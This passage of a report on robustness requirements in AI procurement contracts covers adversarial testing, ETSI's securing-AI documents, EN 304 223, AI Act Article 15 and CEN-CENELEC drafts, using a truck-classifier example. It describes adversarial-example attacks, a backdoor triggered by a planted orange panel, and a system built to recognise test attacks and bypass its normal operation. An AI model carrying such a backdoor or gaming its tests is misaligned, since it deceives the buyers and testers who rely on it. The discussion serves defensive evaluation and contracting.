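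Testing with plenty of random noise instead would not avoid these problems, as the two-neuron network from the discussion of formal proofs shows. Its output is correct for every change of up to about 0.122 in each input. If the limit is 0.13, failures occur, but only in one small corner of the permitted range. Random changes land there about once in 390 tries, so a tester has a 46 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials. The tester would then correctly report that the random failure rate is below 1 per cent, even though an attacker who calculates the harmful direction always reaches that corner on the first attempt.

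The gap becomes much wider with more inputs. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the truck classifier's 150,528 inputs has the same small effect on the truck score. If an attacker shifts them all in the harmful direction, the effects add up. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is typically smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of inputs. If an attacker needs shifts of two units to change the label, random shifts of two units will typically change the lead by only about a quarter of one per cent. Real networks are less regular, so the factor is only a rough guide, but it explains why random noise can leave the label unchanged when an attack of the same size changes it.

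Splitting methods do not close this gap either. For the simplified classifier, the probability that random shifts all point in the harmful direction is about 10 to the power of −45,000, far below the 10 to the power of −50 at which nine of the collision-avoidance cases wrongly passed. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary. They add that their method can miss counterexamples that are too rare, including some with zero probability under the input model.

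A worst-case test is a poor guide to how a network handles accidental faults. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that adversarial measures are often inappropriate when disturbances occur by chance, and propose measuring the average risk over random corruptions instead. Electronic noise in a camera is random, so failure on a pattern that the noise would practically never produce is an irrelevant reason for a buyer to reject a weather-monitoring network.

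If random noise within the limit causes even one failure, an attacker with the same limit can succeed on that photograph, because the noisy image is itself a successful attack. If the noise causes no failures, the attacker's success rate could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A contract for a system that will face real attackers therefore needs a separate attack test with its own threshold. A pass shows only that the network resisted the attacks used in the test, so the contract must specify the size of the change, the attacker's access to the network, the attack programs, their steps and restarts, and when the search stops.

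### What a buyer can use from the draft

The draft goes further than the two published documents towards supplying the five parts of an enforceable clause. For the property, it requires the organisation to specify objectives and metrics but does not prescribe which ones. It requires a documented domain but covers the intensity of each perturbation only in a recommendation. It requires a threshold for three of its families of measure and connects the result to a verdict, which ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not do. It does not give the threshold's value or define "drop".

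For the test procedure, the standard requires datasets that represent the domain and a record of how the organisation selected, generated or altered the data. That record would be useful evidence in a dispute about whether the test photographs were fair. The standard does not specify the number of photographs, the allowance for chance, the strength of an attack, who carries out the test, or any consequence for the supplier.

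A clause that requires only conformity with the draft would get the buyer better documents than a clause that cites the technical report. But the supplier would still choose the threshold, so the buyer could not reject the network for being fragile.

The draft works better as a checklist for the buyer's own clause. The buyer can adopt its duties to test perturbations in combination, judge each part of the domain separately and repeat the tests during operation, and then fill in the numbers. If the contract incorporates the whole text, a supplier with 40 failures in 1,000 could use one sentence in the draft to argue that its system "shall be considered robust", even though the result falls short of the 95 per cent confidence the contract asks for. The contract should state that its own decision rule prevails over the draft's.

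## ETSI's Securing AI group and its security standard EN 304 223

The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods has only two sentences on measuring resistance to deliberate attack. ETSI's work on AI is mainly about attacks, and in December 2025 ETSI produced a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires testing, documentation and disclosure, but gives no figure for how robust a network must be.

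### From industry group to technical committee

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of the three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC. According to ETSI (2026), its more than 900 members include companies, universities and governments, and come from over 60 countries.

An industry specification group called Securing AI (SAI) did ETSI's early work in this area, publishing a problem statement in December 2020 and a report on defences in March 2021. According to the disclaimer in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), a group report represents the views of the members who took part, and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

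A technical committee with the same name later took over from the group. The committee's chair, Cadzow, lists its publications from February 2024 onwards in *Polish presidency AI workshop*. The committee revised the group's reports and took its own requirements through ETSI's approval procedure for European Standards, which involves the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries.

### Three reports on attacks, defences and tests

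Three of the committee's technical reports are relevant to robustness. None contains requirements. However, ETSI's technical reports, unlike those of ISO and IEC, can contain recommendations marked by "should".

ETSI's current problem statement, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), outlines how to test a model. The tester sets aside part of the training data, uses it to check the finished model, and adds adversarial tests for previously unseen inputs. For the truck classifier, the photographs set aside will mostly show the same roads and weather as the rest of the training set, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how it performs in fog. ETSI adds that standardising adversarial testing and formal verification will be important for robustness, but does not attempt to do so in this document.

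ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) updates its 2021 report on defences. According to ETSI (2021), some defences protect the training process and others protect the finished model from evasion (adversarial examples), theft and data extraction. A defence can change the model itself or leave it unchanged and, for example, screen its inputs. The report catalogues defences rather than tests, but a tester can use it to identify the supplier's defence and then pick an attack that gets round it. This matters because new attacks can defeat older defences. Researchers devised the Carlini/Wagner attack, for instance, to show that defensive distillation did not work as a defence.

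ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) is the most useful of the three to a tester. It covers how to produce attacks, judge whether testing is sufficient, and decide whether each test has passed.

ETSI compares 20 ways of producing adversarial examples, 12 of which need a copy of the network. FGSM, the single-step attack in the ISO/IEC draft, is fast, but ETSI rates the quality of its examples as low because they are relatively far from the original image. Carlini/Wagner is slow but produces examples of very high quality. It has no upper limit on the size of the change, so it always succeeds eventually, and every network would fail a contract test based on the number of successes. The tester should instead record the smallest successful change for each photograph and count how many of these changes are within the agreed limit.

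That limit depends on how the parties measure size, and ETSI lists three common measures:

| Change to the truck photograph | Largest change to any number | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | Numbers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number shifts by 2 units | 2 | 776 | 150,528 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255 | 442 | 3 |

The first change is smaller by the first measure and larger by the other two. A clause that allows the attacker "small changes" without naming a measure does not specify which change counts as smaller.

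The result of projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterative attack in the ISO/IEC draft, depends heavily on its step size. ETSI describes a variant, auto-PGD, that adjusts the step size as it runs. If a contract specifies auto-PGD, the supplier can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size, but the contract still has to fix the number of steps and restarts.

A tester can judge progress by measuring how much of the network's internal range the tests have reached. One method divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into equal sections, then counts the sections that the test inputs reach. If a network has 1,000 neurons with ten sections each, a test that reaches 7,200 of the 10,000 sections has 72 per cent coverage. This shows that the inputs were varied, but the network could have failed on all of them. ETSI considers such measures insufficient when developers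 use the tests to make a network more robust. It suggests stopping when a robustness measure meets a goal set before testing, but it doesn't give a value for that goal.

One way to reach a verdict is differential testing, which runs two systems on the same inputs and treats any disagreement as a fault. A buyer could compare the new truck classifier with the one already in service without labelling any photographs. But as ETSI points out, the old one may be wrong, so somebody still has to check the disagreements.

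ETSI also warns testers to check that a system has not been built to recognise the test attacks and bypass its normal operation. A buyer can guard against this by generating new attacks on the delivered network from photographs the supplier has never seen.

### From a British code to a European Standard

EN 304 223 began as British government guidance, the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on the code in summer 2024 and published it on 31 January 2025, with an implementation guide by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect. DSIT planned to submit both texts to ETSI.

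ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and the guide as a technical report, TR 104 128, in May. The approval procedure for the European Standard ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The resulting standard, EN 304 223 version 2.1.1, is ETSI's 16-page *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

The European Standard kept the specification's provision on withstanding attacks unchanged but narrowed the main one on testing. The specification required developers to test all models that they released, while the European Standard requires them to test only those released to "System Operators and/or End-users". A company that sells a half-finished network to another developer may therefore not have to test it. The second developer still has to assess the security risks of any external component it uses.

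Participating countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Slovenia published the ETSI text in January 2026. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) promotes the standard as supporting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but its entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related directive or regulation. A buyer should not assume that conformity with the standard brings a presumption of conformity with EU law.

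### What EN 304 223 requires, and of whom

The standard has 13 principles in five life-cycle phases. They contain 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 are only recommendations. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported the same total for the technical specification.

| Phase | Subjects of the principles | Provisions | With "shall" |
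|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness; secure design; threats and risks; human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Protecting assets; infrastructure; supply chain; documentation; testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | Communication with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updates; monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 |

EN 304 223 is least binding on testing and maintenance, where a buyer of a robust network most needs binding provisions. Only two of the six provisions on testing and three of the eight on maintenance use the binding "shall".

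ETSI assigns most duties to a role. A developer creates or adapts the model, a system operator deploys or maintains it, and a data custodian controls the data. One organisation can have several roles. If an army buys the truck classifier and installs it on its own aircraft, the supplier is the developer and the army is the system operator. If the supplier also installs and maintains it under a service contract, the supplier is a system operator too.

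These provisions matter most for robustness:

| Provision | Who | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and system operators | Design and implement the system to withstand attacks | Shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers | Tell system operators about threats that they cannot resolve | Shall |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developers and system operators | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Shall |
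| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Keep an audit trail of the design and of maintenance plans | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers | Give that documentation to system operators | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Developers | Document limitations and potential failure modes | Should |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | Test before release, as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators | Test before deployment, with developers' support | Shall |
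| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers and system operators | Use independent security testers | Should |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | Share test findings with system operators | Should |
| 5.4.1-1 | Developers | Provide security updates where possible | Shall |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | Test a major update as if it were a new model | Should |

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires the system to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but gives a court or arbitrator no figure for deciding whether a supplier has met that requirement. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors through specially crafted inputs, and sets no limit on the attacker's skill or on the size of the change. If one successful attack is a breach, practically every image classifier is in breach. A supplier would reply that the duty concerns how it designed the system, and that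 training the network on attacked images was enough. It could add that ETSI expects a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems despite controls.

The testing duty is clearer but easier to meet. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires the supplier to test the network as part of a security assessment, but it does not require the network to pass. A supplier that runs FGSM on 50 photographs, finds that the network mislabels 48 of them, and releases it anyway has still met the duty.

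The supplier also does not have to hand over the full results, because the standard only recommends sharing them. It must, however, report threats that it cannot resolve, so it would have to tell the army that the network is vulnerable to FGSM, but it could leave out the number 48.

If the army is the system operator, it is responsible for the test before deployment. A contract that only requires the supplier to conform to EN 304 223 therefore leaves the army to run and pay for this test. The supplier must give "support", but the standard doesn't define how much. The contract should state what that support includes, such as a copy of the network, technical staff for a set number of days, and the attack programs the supplier used.

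The buyer and supplier could disagree about whether a retrained network must be tested again. The buyer could argue that it is a newly released model, so the supplier has to test it under 5.2.5-1. The supplier could answer that this reading would make 5.4.1-2 pointless, because that provision only recommends a new security test after a major update. The buyer can avoid the dispute by making the recommendation binding in the contract and defining a major update as any change to the weights.

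### The guide and the conformity documents

EN 304 223 has no normative references, which are documents a user needs to apply a standard. ETSI lists the guide and the conformance document as background not required for conformance, so neither can add a test method to the standard unless the contract cites that document.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a 74-page companion to the earlier technical specification. For each provision, it describes the threat and gives examples for four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a provider of large language models, and a small organisation with an openly available language model. The fraud detector is the closest of these to an image classifier on an aircraft, since both sort inputs into classes.

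ETSI suggests defending against attacks by modelling the threats, choosing a control for each one and linking every control to specific test cases. The fraud detector's developer would include evasion attacks in its penetration tests and report where they succeed more often. In ETSI's example, they succeed more often when the transaction involves a vendor the customer has used before. A similar report on the truck classifier might show that attacks succeed more often when the truck is partly in shadow. An analyst could use that information, but the guide gives no acceptable success rate for the attacks, and methods of verifying conformity are outside the guide's scope.

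TS 104 216 covers those methods. EN 304 223 names this conformance assessment document as guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described TS 104 216 as still in development in January 2026, so a buyer should check its status before citing it. The provisions it assesses contain no robustness figure, so even a finished version is more likely to specify the evidence for a test than the score a network needs.

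ETSI's testing committee has published other documents that a buyer might confuse with this companion. TR 103 910 gives metrics for the correctness, robustness, bias and security of machine-learning systems, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced on 27 January, describes a method for automatically and continually checking systems that change through retraining. Once a buyer has a threshold, this method could help them check whether the system still meets it in service.

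There is little evidence that purchasers use EN 304 223, and no sign of a certification scheme or government purchasing scheme that requires it. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme that promotes AI standards, presents it as a baseline that organisations can cite in supplier requirements and procurement, and treats conformity assessment as a way to expand its use. The adoptions on record in 2026 are by national standards bodies, whose decision to publish a standard does not oblige any ministry to use it in procurement.

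### Duties that a buyer could enforce

EN 304 223 is strongest on who tests and when, but it leaves gaps in all five parts of an enforceable clause. For the property, it names the threats that a system has to withstand but no aspect of performance, such as the share of trucks found. It recommends documenting the system's intended scope, which could help to define the domain, but sets no limit on the size of an attack. It has no measure or threshold. For the test procedure, it doesn't specify a method, a number of photographs or a rule for the verdict. It gives the buyer no remedy. A developer that finds a weakness it can't fix has to disclose it and have contingency plans to mitigate the risk, but the standard does not forbid it to release the model.

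Several of the "shall" provisions could still give a buyer grounds to reject a delivery or withhold payment if the contract says so. The easiest to check is the duty to release cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of model components that the developer makes available to others. The buyer calculates the hash of the delivered file and compares it with the published one. If they differ, the file is not the one the supplier released, and neither side needs an expert to establish that. As with a proof report, quoting the same hash in the test report links the results to the delivered version.

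A contract can make the test a deliverable by citing provision 5.2.5-1 of version 2.1.1 of the standard, setting a due date before acceptance, and requiring a report that lists every attack, its settings, the photographs used and all the results, including failures. A missing report, or one without the settings, would be an objective breach. The contract can also require the audit trail, the record of where public training data came from, the published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, and the plans for managing and recovering from incidents in the same way.

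The buyer also has to turn some recommendations into duties. The most valuable are independent testing, sharing the findings, documenting failure modes and retesting after major updates. It's better to list the provisions by number, because a sentence such as "the supplier shall comply with all recommendations in EN 304 223" would also make advice on staff newsletters binding.

All these duties require the supplier to do the work and record it. None sets a level of robustness the model must reach, so a supplier could meet them all with a classifier that fails under even a weak attack.

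### The case for process requirements

Process requirements have an advantage over a fixed score when attacks change. A contract signed in 2026 might set a threshold against auto-PGD for a classifier that will fly until 2040. If someone publishes a stronger attack in 2029, the network still meets the threshold but is no longer safe. Security World Market's *New report sets a base line on strategy for securing AI*, which covers ETSI's 2021 report, similarly warns that defences can become less effective as attacks develop. A duty to review threats every year and retest against current attacks would cover the new method without a contract amendment.

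Some attacks also go undetected by a test that perturbs the inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it as a trigger. Suppose the truck classifier has learned to label any truck with a certain orange panel on its roof as a car. Shifting every number by two units will not create an orange panel, so the classifier can do well in the attack test, and a formal proof for such shifts can succeed, despite the backdoor. If one truck in 10,000 carries a similar panel, a test on 1,000 trucks has about a one in ten chance of including such a truck, and would then record a single miss. ETSI's problem statement describes a related case, in which an attacker alters the learning algorithm so that the model fails on chosen inputs but performs correctly on the client's test set.

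Records of the training process give the buyer another way to look for such an attack. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public set of aerial photographs, the buyer can check the supplier's records to see whether the network was trained on it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source and the date and time of collection, because the photographs at a web address can change. Duties to check external components also matter, because a pre-trained network that the supplier bought may already contain a backdoor.

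Access controls reduce risk without changing the network's score. An attacker without a copy of the classifier might need 5,000 trial images to find a change that fools it. If the system accepts 100 images a day from each user, that takes 50 days, which gives the operator time to notice the pattern in the logs. The protection is incomplete because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The attacker can train a substitute network, prepare the image on it and submit only the finished image.

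A buyer who relies on process alone pays for effort and may still receive a fragile product. The ISO/IEC preference for performance requirements supports this objection. Extensive paperwork also favours large suppliers, who already have staff to produce it.

The buyer can measure the truck classifier's resistance to a stated attack, so the contract should set a required score for it. Records and checks on suppliers are a better safeguard against backdoors, because the buyer can't test for every possible one. The consequences of failing to meet these two kinds of requirement should also differ. If the network misses its score, the supplier may need months to retrain it, and rejection may be the only sensible outcome. Holding back part of the payment is usually enough when a training record is missing but the supplier can produce it within a week.

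## European standards for the AI Act's robustness requirement

A supplier that conforms to EN 304 223 has to show separately that its product complies with the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing other standards for that purpose. They plan one on robustness, but it became a separate project only in August 2026. Until a draft appears, a buyer has to work from the Act, the Commission's instructions to the standards bodies, and drafts on related subjects.

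### Article 15 and the duty to declare a level

Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants and the AI in many medical devices. Its duties apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must ensure that the system achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently throughout its life.

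Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers attacks, including adversarial examples and the poisoning of data or models.

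The Act treats conditions such as fog as a matter of robustness and adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity, while ISO/IEC treat both as robustness. If a contract promises "robustness within the meaning of Article 15(4)", the supplier can argue that the promise does not cover attacks.

"As resilient as possible" is also hard to test. If the truck classifier finds 84 per cent of trucks in fog and a rival product finds 91 per cent, the buyer can argue that 91 per cent was possible, and the supplier can reply that it was not on the onboard processor or at the agreed price. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and that the Act acknowledges a lack of benchmarks and measurement methods.

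Two other articles are more useful to a buyer. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, with any known circumstances that could affect it. The provider still chooses this level, but the buyer can make it a warranty in the contract or reject any bid that declares less than it needs.

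### Military and dual-use systems

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. A supplier that builds the truck classifier only for an army therefore has no duties under Article 15, and the army cannot rely on the Act if its contract has no robustness requirement.

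The Act's military exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes. Under recital 24, a system supplied for both military and civilian purposes therefore falls within the Act and its provider must comply, although the military use itself remains excluded. If a military system is later used for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the organisation using it that way must ensure that it complies.

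Article 15 applies only if the system is also high-risk. Suppose the supplier sells the classifier to three customers:

- An army uses it to find vehicles. This use is outside the Act.
- A road operator uses it as a safety component in traffic management, to slow traffic when a lorry has stopped on a motorway. Annex III of the Act lists this kind of use as high-risk, so Article 15 applies.
- A statistics office counts lorries with it. The Act covers this system, but it is almost certainly not high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply.

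An army that buys the road operator's version gets a product with a declared level of robustness and a file of test evidence. But that evidence concerns lorries on motorways, so it is of little use for judging how robust the product would be with lorries under camouflage nets at the edge of a forest. Any retraining for the army would make the evidence even less relevant.

For an exclusively military product, the contract itself has to make the European standards binding, for example by requiring the supplier to meet named clauses as if the system were high-risk. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, can be used this way because its introduction allows use for systems outside the high-risk class.

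### What the Commission ordered

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, in a request known as M/593. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* repealed and replaced it to match the final law. CEN and CENELEC apparently count the replacement as an amendment, M/613. The new request lists ten subjects, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

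The general instructions require the standards to be detailed enough to ensure compliance and, "where applicable", to include testing procedures, objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods of assessing compliance. A standard that cannot cover every intended purpose must at least offer a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess. Standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research. A committee could therefore leave out an attack published last year, even if it defeats most products.

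The decision gives much less detail on robustness than on accuracy. For accuracy, the Commission wants standards that make providers select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels. Where justified, the standards should also establish metrics for particular kinds of system. For robustness, the Commission asks only for specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4). The decision also allows specifications based on process or methodology, so the committee could probably comply with a standard that explains how providers should choose a threshold without setting one.

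International standards can serve as a basis for European standards only if their definitions and aims are compatible with the Act. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness includes the phrase "under any circumstances", which may not fit well with the Act's requirement for an "appropriate level" of robustness.

### How presumption of conformity works

After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The citation creates a presumption of conformity for systems that follow the standard. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts a system's conformity has to disprove it. Providers do not have to use the standard, but those that choose another route have to show that their systems conform.

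The presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and each standard must have an annex that maps its clauses to the Act. If the robustness standard covered faults but not feedback loops, the provider of a system that keeps learning would have to show separately that it meets the requirement on feedback loops.

The presumption of conformity applies between the provider and the authorities. If the road operator's contract requires the classifier to find 90 per cent of lorries in fog and it finds only 84 per cent, the supplier can still be in breach of contract, even with the presumption. But if the contract requires only "compliance with Article 15", a supplier that has followed a cited standard has a strong defence, even if the product performs poorly.

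### The drafts on accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC once planned a single draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number as a draft on transparency, so searching for the robustness draft by its old number can lead to the wrong document. DIN's project page for prEN 18229-2 still has the old title, but its abstract is about transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists robustness separately, as the planned EN 18229-5, and accuracy as part 4. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, and neither had a listed draft later that month.

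| Document | Subject | Status in 2026 | Forecast publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published | – |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry from 28 May | 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft | – |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Begun 4 August | – |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Begun 4 August | – |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development | – |
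| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry from 7 May | 12 January 2027 |

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, reports that EN 18286 has been published and that work is under way on prEN 18281, a draft on computer vision. This draft may be the most relevant standard for an image classifier, though its title refers to methods for measuring accuracy and does not mention robustness.

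The robustness part may resemble the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. Under that draft, the provider determines how much traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose, then checks the system's hazards against a table to see which extra duties apply. For instance, if a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A robustness standard on the same pattern would let the supplier choose its thresholds but require stricter testing where failures do permanent damage. The logging draft's scope is not specific to any sector, and StandICT.eu describes the planned accuracy part in the same words.

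The German standards body DIN published requirements on AI robustness much earlier, in DIN SPEC 92001-2 (December 2020), part of a series on the quality of AI over its life cycle. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full DIN standard because it can come from a small temporary group and does not need the same broad consensus. This one sets separate requirements for adversarial robustness and corruption robustness, which is still a better structure for a contract than a single promise of "robustness". But it covers AI of every kind, and a developer has to supply the attack strengths and pass marks.

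### The cybersecurity draft

The draft standard prEN 18282 deals with Article 15(5). Its scope covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The provider selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these. A clause on testing has headings for choosing the relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows.

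The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution achieves its goal, and the testing clause ends with a subclause on acceptance criteria. That subclause shares a single page with three other headings, so it is very unlikely to contain pass marks for the many kinds of high-risk system. The introduction also suggests this, since it lets a provider use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

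The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but it gives no figure for "small". If an enemy paints large orange stripes on a truck, a supplier that promised robustness to adversarial examples could argue that the change is not small and the promise does not cover it. The draft defines "model evasion" more broadly, as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of input. A buyer worried about paint and nets would be better protected by a contract that uses this term and describes both.

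The draft has no normative references, so a provider can conform to it without using any part of ISO/IEC 24029. The logging draft's normative references are to standards on quality management, logging and risk management. Europe has not adopted the ISO/IEC standard on formal methods. CEN-CENELEC has registered a project to adopt it unchanged, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, but at the end of 2024 the project's last recorded step was from January 2023. The only part of the series that Europe has adopted is the technical report, which contains no requirements. The robustness standard may still draw on the series, most obviously on the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods.

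### Late standards and later duties

The original deadline for the standards was 30 April 2025. That month CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. In June the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that as well, and in October they set a target of the last quarter of 2026.

In its decision, the Commission says more time is needed because the subject is new and technically complex. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Smith also notes that the regulator wants standards in areas where no state of the art exists. Robustness is arguably one of them, since researchers still disagree about how to measure it.

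CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the exceptional measures that the technical boards took to speed up the work. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, the boards skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already reported, and a second edition may follow soon. A contract should specify whether the supplier must then comply with the second edition. The Commission will also check each draft before its enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and this should reduce the risk of a published standard failing the final review.

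*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the postponement should give the committee time to publish the standards.

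The robustness standard may not be ready by 2 December 2027. The forecasts in the table allow eight months from enquiry to publication for cybersecurity and twelve for logging. At those speeds, the robustness draft would have to reach enquiry between December 2026 and April 2027 to be published by then, and the Commission would still have to review and cite it. The two drafts now at enquiry both got there late, cybersecurity by eight months and logging by fifteen. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the robustness work will probably need an extension.

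The new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards, so if the robustness part is late, providers will have to comply with Article 15(4) without a presumption of conformity. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities face a stricter rule. A private road operator that buys an established model in 2027 may therefore get no statutory protection, and should put its robustness requirement in the contract.

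### One general standard or many specific ones

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a general robustness standard can work. They think the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model, and that a single standard for all sectors leaves the choice of test to the provider. They compare two systems that seem similar because both detect disease using convolutional neural networks, a type of model often used for images.

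The first system finds kidney cancer in images of stained tissue. Its researchers trained it on images from the Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection, and tested it on images from Aachen. To test its robustness, they ran six adversarial attacks, including FGSM and PGD, at three strengths each. They measured how often the attacks succeeded and how far they reduced the AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one.

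The second system screens chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on an American collection. They measured how much the AUROC changed between the two populations and did not run any attacks.

The comparison shows how much freedom researchers have, but it doesn't show that each system needed only the test it received. The cancer detector also moved from one country's images to another's, and someone could tamper with an X-ray as easily as with a tissue slide. A general standard could require both providers to test for attacks and for a change of hospital, or to justify leaving one out. Specifying how large a fall in AUROC is acceptable would be harder, because that depends on what doctors do with the result.

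As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose combining general standards, which would set shared principles and terms, with standards for each domain, which would list the likely perturbations, their causes and suitable countermeasures. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experience between formal revisions of the standards.

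A repository would stay current longer than a printed standard, but contracts would need to cite a dated entry, because a test that changes after signature could lead to a dispute. Someone would also have to vet the contributions, because suppliers have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass. Including a method in the repository would not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

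The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, favours a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues report that it still wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. They consider this combination hardly feasible and note that the Commission's own request allows specifications for individual sectors.

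The standards committee's workload supports the Joint Research Centre's position. Annex III lists eight areas, so writing a robustness standard for each would add eight documents to the work of a committee that needed emergency measures to finish the general standards. Even a standard for a single area would be too broad to set a pass mark, since "critical infrastructure" covers both traffic cameras and water-pressure sensors.

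Fixed numerical thresholds would also cause problems. A requirement to detect 90 per cent of lorries is stricter than necessary for sorting archive photographs and may be far too lax for detecting a lorry stopped in a tunnel. The tests used to check these thresholds also become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues cite research suggesting that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, whereas the robustness standard had no listed draft three years after the Commission first requested it.

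However, much of what the ISO/IEC drafts leave open depends little on the sector. X-rays and trucks raise much the same questions about how to count independent trials, how to allow for chance, and how many steps and restarts an attack test needs at a minimum. A general standard could settle these questions without setting an accuracy figure. The limits of the domain and the threshold do depend on the use, which a buyer usually knows better than a standards committee does.

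### The five parts of a clause

The Act and the cybersecurity draft fill in the five parts of an enforceable clause only partly:

| Part | AI Act | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without a measure | Resistance to named kinds of attack and to model flaws |
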